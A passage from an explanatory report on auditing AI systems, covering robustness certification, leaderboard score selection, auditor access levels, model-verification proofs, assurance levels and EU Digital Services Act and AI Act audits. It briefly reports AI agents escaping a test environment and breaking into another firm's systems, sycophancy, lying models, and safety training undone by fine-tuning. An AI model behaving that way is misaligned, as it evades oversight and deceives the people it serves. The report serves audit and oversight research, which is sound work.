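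Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version of the model at another health system and found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions. Local training may explain part of the difference, but the hospitals and methods also differed. When they measured performance by patient, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They saw no drift, but the study lasted less than six months.

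### Testing by attack

An auditor can test robustness against deliberate attack by attacking the system. If the attack fails, either the system is strong or the attack was weak, and a vendor that chooses the attack can choose a weak one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many robustness tests use mismatched models, unverified attack software and unequal amounts of computing, so their results can create a false sense of security. It proposes AttackBench, which ranks attack programs under identical conditions so that testers can choose a strong one. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) recounts that independent researchers have often broken published defences for image classifiers soon after their release. Results in that field became more reliable once researchers agreed on exactly how much an attacker may change an image.

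### Certified robustness

Certification replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that none exists within stated limits. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to do this for large image classifiers. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs each copy through an ordinary classifier and returns the most common answer. A small malicious change to the image can shift the proportion of each answer only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large enough lead.

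Let σ be the strength of the noise, *p*A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer and *p*B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winning answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than the radius *R*:

*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (0.9 becomes 1.28). The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. If the auditor cautiously assigns all the losing votes to the runner-up, the formula simplifies to *R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*A).

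For example, an auditor might run a classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph of a stop sign, with σ at 0.5, and find that it labels 90,000 of them "stop sign". Because this is a sample, the auditor uses a lower bound on the true share, which is about 0.897 at 99.9% confidence. This gives *R* = 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63. Within this radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by 63% of its full range, or 100 values by 6.3% each, and the answer would still be "stop sign".

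Even if all 100,000 copies had produced the same answer, the radius would be only about 1.9 because, as with the rule of three, observing no failures does not prove that the probability of failure is zero.

The guarantee covers only this photograph, so the auditor has to repeat the calculation for every other one. It does not cover larger changes, and rotating the image slightly or putting a large sticker on the sign can change the pixel values by much more than 0.63 in total. The certificate also does not show that the answer is correct, since a wrong answer can be just as stable. It applies only to the full voting procedure, so a vendor that sells the ordinary classifier without the vote is selling an uncertified product.

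The protection also reduces accuracy. In tests on 500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% at a radius of 3. The stronger noise needed for the larger radius cut accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%.

A certificate for one size of change may be little evidence of robustness to a slightly larger one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used another verification method to test a small classifier on images slanted to one side. The method certified 76 of 100 images at one degree of slant and 4 at twice that. Some of the other 96 may have been safe, because the method had a 20-minute limit per image. An auditor should ask which sizes of change the vendor tested and how it chose them.

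More recent work has extended certification without removing these limits. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids smoothing, which needs thousands of runs per image and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. It instead limits how fast a network's output can change as the input changes, which gives certificates with no element of chance and works for models with a billion parameters. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that take both pictures and text, but only against changes to the picture. For language models, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) covers variations in wording that are not designed as attacks. It can guarantee performance up to a stated failure rate, but for standard models only on some tasks and to a limited extent. A vendor that calls its chatbot "certified robust" without naming the inputs and the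 permitted changes is claiming more than these methods can prove.

### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, shows how a developer can gain from unreported test runs, although it measures general quality rather than robustness. A user types a question and votes for the better of two answers from anonymous models. LMArena turns the votes into scores, which developers quote in their publicity.

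Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

Every score includes some luck, which favours a developer with many attempts. To show this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is only noise. That is correct, but the noise benefits a developer that publishes only the higher score. If the margins,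 about 21 points either way, are 95% intervals, publishing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds about 22.

The size of the advantage from private testing is disputed. The summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. More votes narrow the margin of error, so a gain of this size is plausible from luck alone.

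However, private versions usually differ from one another. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, one scored 1,059 and the other 1,097. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best version. This is convincing if a higher score means a better model in general, which Singh and colleagues doubt. When they trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so the result does not carry over to live votes from people.

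Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena is defending its leaderboard. LMArena also says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may use it.

Singh and colleagues want every score published permanently and private versions limited, for example to three at a time. LMArena made a milder promise to label a score "provisional" if the developer has tested more than ten versions at once, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. New votes remove the luck from the published score, but readers still cannot see how the discarded versions performed.

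The researchers could count Meta's private versions only because those versions were answering members of the public. Tests that a developer runs on its own computers leave no record outside the company. To learn how many runs came before the published one, an auditor has to rely on the developer's logs or get the developer to register each test before running it.

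## How much access does an auditor need, and is the audited system the one in use?

The access an auditee grants limits what an auditor can conclude. An auditor needs the developer's logs to count its private test runs, and patient records to test a sepsis model.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish access to a system's outputs, to its internals, and to the records of how a firm built it. Public information, which auditors can use without permission, is a lower level of access than any of these.

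| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Marketing, manuals and any test results the firm releases | Whether the firm's claims are consistent and have published evidence behind them |
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | How the system behaves on those inputs and on others drawn in the same way |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability of each possible answer | How close the system came to answering differently |
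| White-box | All the internals, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), with permission to retrain a copy | Which internal features drive a result, and what the model can do without its safeguards |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and, in some proposals, staff | How the firm built the system, what it knew about faults and how it responded |

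With public information, the ACLU could compare Aon's website with its manual. With black-box access, an auditor could submit invented test answers and look at the scores. Only internal documents and interviews could show whether the people who wrote "bias-free" knew about the score gaps.

### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. It lets the auditor observe the system's behaviour directly instead of relying on the firm's description of it. Without seeing the code, an auditor can run the same test on competing products, repeat it after a vendor retrains its model, and try cases that have not yet come up. Cen and Alur accept that an auditor cannot learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from such tests.

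Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than the ability to query the system. As with any robustness test, queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. An auditor who can see the system's internals can search for failures more efficiently. With an image classifier, the auditor can calculate which pixel changes would push the system towards a wrong answer, instead of trying changes at random. The auditor can also retrain a copy to test whether safety training holds. Developers train chatbots to withhold dangerous knowledge, but further training on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. Retraining can therefore expose knowledge that an auditor limited to queries may never find.

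Access to a model's internals might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its users' biases. An auditor could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and find no difference in the answers to a few hundred questions. The evidence would be stronger if the auditor also could not tell from the model's internal activity which politics the user had professed, since a model can hardly adapt its answers to a view it does not represent internally. Auditors cannot yet rely on this kind of evidence, because researchers cannot interpret large models thoroughly and a better analysis might detect what the first one missed.

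Cen and Alur also want deeper access where the question requires it, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Neither paper measured how much each extra level of access improves an audit.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how these three resources affect the quality of an audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe had a fixed amount of access (from the system's answer alone to all its internal layers), data (the number of queries) and computing power (the size of the probe). They scored every combination and drew curves connecting those that gave equally good audits. If a curve connects deep access and few queries with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

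The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions, in 1,650 small classifiers. For all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the outputs.

In the second task, the probe had to determine whether the answer a developer reported was the system's actual answer to the auditor's query. The measure was AUROC, as in the sepsis studies. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, however many queries they had. Probes with access to the classifier's raw score and internal layers averaged about 0.69.

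The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, a parameter being one of a model's weights. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer, and each further layer opened added 0.01 or less. The average covers large differences between models, though. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, so an access rule based on one model may not suit another.

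These estimates of how far extra queries can replace access to the model are rough. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, and the probes learned from labelled examples of lies and false reports, which a working auditor seldom has. Even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors' AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Still, auditors and vendors can use the results when negotiating access. A vendor that refuses to open its model for a fairness audit can offer more queries instead, and the auditor loses little. Extra queries help much less if the auditor has to judge whether the answers are genuine.

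Real investigations can be narrower than any of these experiments. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

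### Is the audited system the one in use?

An auditor who sees only selected outputs cannot tell from them whether the system being audited is the one the public uses. The two systems can differ without any dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the software around a model, such as its standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. These changes can alter the system's behaviour while the model itself stays the same, and can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

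One remedy is for the auditor to pick responses at random from those the system gave to real users and check whether each came from the audited version. By the same arithmetic as for a clean test record, the auditor needs 59 picks for a 95% chance of catching another version that produces 5% of the responses, and 299 if it produces only 1%. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since the auditor handles real people's job applications or medical questions. The firm also usually keeps the records, so they may be incomplete, and the auditor needs some way to recognise a response from another version.

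Unannounced repeat tests do not rely on the firm's records. They also give the firm no time to prepare, unlike the scheduled inspections that English hospitals cleaned up for. For language models, such a test can compare a service's answers with those of a known copy of the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that clearly distinguished 16 models, including models from the same family, and needs only 250 requests. In *KBF* (2026), seven of 28 services that resell access to other companies' models gave answers statistically inconsistent with the expected model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a third of the tested services offering Llama, Meta's open model, deviated from the reference weights.

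A deviation does not prove cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest service may run the right model with settings different from the auditor's, so the auditor has to allow for every legitimate way of running it. A match is also limited evidence, because it covers only the days when the auditor tested.

### Cryptographic proof

A firm can tie itself to one version of a model by publishing a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but if the firm later changes them, the new weights won't match the code. Anyone can recalculate the code if the weights are public. When they are secret, the commitment shows only that the firm has fixed on some set of weights, and the firm still has to prove that a particular answer came from them.

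Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation exist, but they are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an established method took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes checking only a sample of the computation. The customer can do this in about 12 milliseconds, but the proof then has to include some of the model's weights.

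Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a run of about 4,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Depending on the amount of text, a proof for this model took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. That is too slow for every answer but practical for a sample. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, proving the 59 picks in the earlier example would cost less than four dollars. However, Sable suits only models with public weights, because someone who collected about 20,000 proofs could work out secret weights.

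FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps the weights secret and can handle a model with 400 billion parameters. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server takes to read in the text. More importantly, Song objects that FlashProve, like most such systems, proves the behaviour of a simplified model that calculates in whole numbers, while commercial services run the original. A firm could serve the simplified model to everyone, but in Solberg's test its most likely next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. Song proposes checking random pieces of the original computation instead, allowing for rounding.

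Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the committed model produced the answer. To show that the model is also fair, a firm can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) use one to show that the gap between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes stays below a limit. They calculate the limit from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population, such as census averages, so the proof needs no individual records. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, and the largest language models are thousands of times bigger.

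Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, combine commitments, live sampling and zero-knowledge proofs:

1. The firm commits to a model and proves that it meets a chosen fairness threshold on a test data set.
2. Each time the system answers a customer, the customer sends the auditor a commitment to the query, so the firm cannot alter its records later.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the answered queries, and the firm proves that the committed model produced those answers and that the fairness threshold also holds for real customers.

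Customers wait less than a quarter of a second longer for an answer, and the later audit takes just under 10 seconds per query for a model with 42.5 million parameters. *FairProof* (2024) instead gives each customer a separate fairness certificate. Franzese and colleagues say each certificate took about four minutes for a network with 130 parameters.

None of these proofs can show that the data were accurate. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) goes furthest, since it also proves that the firm trained the model on a data set it had committed to. But if that data set records the wrong sex for half the applicants, the proof is still valid even though the fairness figure is meaningless. OATH assumes that every query includes the person's group, but most of New York's published bias audits lacked that information for some applicants. The firm or a regulator must still choose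 the fairness metric and the threshold.

Secure hardware is an alternative to proofs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the firm load its model, and the auditor its tests, into a sealed part of a processor, so that neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the tests and signs the results, and users can then check a public register to confirm that they are using the audited model. Song objects that this shifts trust to the chip maker, since everyone must rely on its keys and software.

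### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much of this checking the auditor did. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Any intentional concealment |
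| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, extensive documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

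In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, reached by only some very recent assessments. At that level, the auditor largely accepts the firm's statements without verifying them. Checking that the audited model is the one in use begins at AAL-2, which they expected to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if firms invested in it. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments. This gives them an interest in demand for more thorough ones, but it also makes their modest view of current practice more believable.

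### Firms' objections and the replies

Firms resist deeper access for three main reasons. They fear losing trade secrets, and Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even black-box access to extract training data and train imitation models. They also worry about security, because a thief who obtains the weights can run the model without its safeguards. And the training data or user records may contain personal information, which even European regulators may handle only as far as necessary and proportionate. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI law, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code, which Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

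Firms can reduce these risks without limiting auditors to black-box tests. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their own analyses on the firm's servers while the weights stay there. Some intermediate results would still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to settle disputes over particular requests. For unrestricted access, auditors can work in a secure room on the firm's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements add legal penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues also argue that a firm's own employees may be a greater danger to its secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

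Technical protection for both sides is less mature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried evaluations inside secure hardware, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Auditors also need protection, especially those who work without the firm's consent. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who did so. A legal safe harbour would shield people who test AI systems in good faith from such threats. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover only auditors who follow established good practice, so that a careless auditor remains liable for any harm. A safe harbour does not oblige a firm to give access, and a firm with something to hide would do best to refuse if refusing had no consequences. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference when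 a firm refuses without good reason, as financial auditors do.

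## What can an auditor verify about legal compliance?

An auditor with access to a firm's records can also check whether the firm obeys the law. Some laws only require a firm to have a procedure, while others require it to follow the procedure or achieve a result with it. The auditor needs different evidence for each kind of requirement and may reach a different verdict on each.

Suppose a vendor of hiring software must monitor its tool for bias. Its written policy requires an analyst to calculate impact ratios for men and women every quarter and to investigate any ratio below 0.8. To check that the procedure exists, an auditor reads the policy, confirms that management approved it and that an analyst is assigned to the job, and passes the vendor. To check that staff follow the procedure, the auditor asks for the last four quarterly reports and fails the vendor if the analyst skipped a quarter.

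Suppose all four reports are there and every ratio is above 0.9. To check that the monitoring works, the auditor has to recalculate the ratios from the applicants' data, and might find this:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 360 of 600 (60%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Office jobs | 60 of 400 (15%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 0.75 |
| All jobs together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 0.95 |

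The tool selects women at three-quarters of the men's rate in both kinds of job. But the analyst pooled all the jobs, and more women than men applied for the warehouse jobs, where the tool selects most applicants. As a result, the disparity almost disappears from the combined figures. The vendor's staff follow its procedure for detecting bias, but the procedure misses this bias.

A small vendor may have no written policy but employ an engineer who checks every type of job after each update. Its monitoring works, but the vendor would fail an audit based only on documents.

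Auditors call the firm's own checks "controls". In controls-based testing, they examine whether those checks are well designed and whether staff carry them out. In substantive testing, they examine the results directly, as with the table above. Controls-based testing is cheaper, but its value depends on the quality of the firm's controls.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best test so far of what compliance audits find. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many of the Act's duties concern the algorithms that recommend posts, remove content and target advertising, though it is not specifically about AI. The European Commission, which enforces the extra duties, designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

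Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Under Article 37, each company must have an independent auditor assess its compliance with these and other duties at least once a year. The auditor rates compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends changes where the rating is not fully positive. The company then publishes the report and explains what it will do about the recommendations.

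Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the auditors' opinions from the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the audited platforms, so it is partly reviewing its own work.

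| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook, Instagram) |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

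An earlier KPMG count, in Compact's *From regulation to reality*, found that 18 of the 19 first-round reports were negative. On either count, most platforms passed on most individual duties but failed overall, because a single negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative.

These auditors sometimes found that their clients had not complied, which counts against the idea that paid audits only make clients look compliant. In 2025, 43% of reports were negative on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. On the much vaguer duty in Article 35 to reduce systemic risks, 9% were negative, 43% were positive with comments, and in 17% the auditor reached no conclusion. The results may differ because an auditor can check whether a notification was sent, whereas there is no agreed standard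 for how much risk reduction is enough. Platforms may also be better at reducing risks than at sending notifications.

The two rounds of audits are not quite comparable, although KPMG interprets the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% as steady improvement. Four platforms were new in 2025, and the percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform, but its auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each grade once for every duty in the article. One critical auditor also dropped out, for reasons unrelated to better compliance.

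### How X's negative findings disappeared

FTI's 2024 audit of X was the only one in the first round to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed data risks separately but could not produce the document. According to Albert, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. X argued that the Commission was already investigating it and might interpret the law differently.

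X then hired another auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on any duty under investigation. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on individual duties in X's 2025 report, but BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. A reader who compared only the conclusions on individual duties would think X had fixed its problems.

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group advises auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that Article 37 contains no such exception and that the auditors' reports praise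 the platforms for cooperating fully. Holznagel's argument is stronger, because an auditor never has all the evidence and can state what it examined and found without predicting the Commission's decision.

### What the auditors tested

When auditors did reach a conclusion on the risk duties, it was mostly about procedure. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors generally checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment, linked each risk to a countermeasure and kept its paperwork in line with the law. EU rules on these audits also require the auditor to analyse whether the countermeasures work.

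The campaign groups Liberties and EPD found that the platforms' second round of risk assessments lacked measurable outcomes, such as how far an algorithm amplifies harmful posts. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can judge whether a countermeasure works.

Holznagel read most of the first-round reports and found little sign of broad testing. EY, for example, described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. As with robustness tests, an auditor can learn almost nothing from one success about how often the mechanism fails. EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements for TikTok and LinkedIn.

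The auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, ruled this out, so EY used the DSA's wording as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's suspensions start at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block in the country concerned, which Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient. But the audit report made this threshold public, so regulators and campaigners can now challenge it.

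If auditors interpret a duty differently, their verdicts aren't comparable. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined audits of eight platforms' duty to let influencers label paid content. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with different rigour. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) also found significant problems in how the first 19 audits verified platforms' published data.

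*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) predicted much of this before the first reports appeared. It warned that the standardised methods of traditional auditing firms could crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms.

### Did the Commission reach the same conclusions?

The Commission can request information, open an investigation, issue a preliminary finding and make a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Its findings provide an outside check on the auditors, though a preliminary finding is only an accusation that the company can still answer.

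| Platform and duty | Auditor's opinion | Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress: assess and reduce risks | None in 2024 | Breach; fine of €550 million in July 2026 |
| TikTok: protect minors | None in 2024 | Preliminary finding of breach in July 2026 |
| TikTok: reduce risks, including those from its feed | None in 2024 | Preliminary finding of breach over the feed in November 2026 |
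| X: assess and reduce risks | Negative in 2024, none in 2025 | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| Pornhub: protect minors | Negative in 2025 and 2026 | Objects that age checks are too easy to get round |

Auditor and regulator agree most clearly about Pornhub. The site refuses to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub's auditor, again FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant for the second year running. Urfi (2026), in *Az Európai Bizottsággal alkudoznak a nagy pornóoldalak, hogy elkerüljék a nagyobb bírságokat*, reports that the Commission also considers the age checks at Pornhub and similar sites too weak, and that the sites are negotiating with it over fines. Pornhub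 still had no site-wide age verification after the first negative opinion, so agreement between auditor and regulator had not yet changed its behaviour.

AliExpress and TikTok offer no comparison, because their first auditor, KPMG, withheld its opinion on the duties concerned. AliExpress was fined for failing to tackle the sale of unsafe and counterfeit goods. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that the company considers the fine disproportionate. The accusations against TikTok concern risks to minors such as cyberbullying (MediaPost, *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026) and a "rabbit hole effect" in its recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

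The shopping site Temu had published no audit by December 2025. The Commission fined it €200 million in 2026 for breaches similar to AliExpress's.

The auditor and the European Commission came closest to openly contradicting each other over X's public archive of advertisements. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching three transparency duties. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the archive's unreliability among the breaches, along with paid "blue checkmarks" that deceived users. The third breach was obstructing researchers' access to data. X had cited the independent audit's conclusions in defence of the archive, but the Commission addressed that argument in its full decision and still found a breach (European Commission, 2026).

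These few cases cannot show how often DSA auditors are right. The Commission investigates duties where it suspects a breach, and most auditors then withhold their opinion on those duties. The published opinions therefore mostly cover duties that the Commission has not investigated.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of any AI system it classes as high-risk to complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale. This is a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Terzis and colleagues note that only some applications need a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to do such assessments. Under Article 43, whether one is needed depends on the type of system.

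| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised EU standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever that product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

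The rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU legislators agreed on the later dates in 2026.

A vendor of hiring tests like Aon's will therefore assess its own product, so the procedure is a first-party audit. The vendor checks its quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that its development process and post-sale monitoring plan match the documentation. In the bias-monitoring example, the vendor could honestly confirm all of this without noticing that it pools the wrong jobs. The Act requires providers to look for bias in their data but sets no minimum impact ratio.

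Self-assessment has legal force, but enforcement depends on an authority investigating. The provider signs a declaration that the system complies, and authorities can demand the documents behind it. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

A notified body can run its own tests and, if those and other reasonable means are not enough, ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. Voluntary audits rarely include this white-box access.

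### Certificates for management systems

Many companies advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to control its AI work. The company must assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certifier reviews the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company follows its procedures. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check every year.

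ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. These rules make it harder for a certifier to sell a short audit by someone who has never examined an AI system.

A 42001 certificate does not show that any particular model is fair, accurate or robust. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, and the certifier does not have to test the model. Two certified vendors could sell hiring tools with impact ratios of 0.95 and 0.60. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer has to check that the product is included. The certificate alone does not prove compliance with the AI Act either, because the Act regulates individual systems as well as the organisations that make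 them.

The standard requires a company to evaluate whether its management system is effective, but the company chooses the objectives for that evaluation. A vendor whose only objective is to produce four monitoring reports a year could meet that objective every year with the pooled figures.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois has passed a law requiring audits based on companies' own commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies to developers of the most capable "frontier" models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it resembles earlier laws in California and New York but adds a yearly independent audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first US law to require third-party audits of large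 AI developers, and the requirement applies to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Each developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems from intruders and governs itself. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the audit tests whether the developer complies with this framework. The audits start on 1 January 2028.

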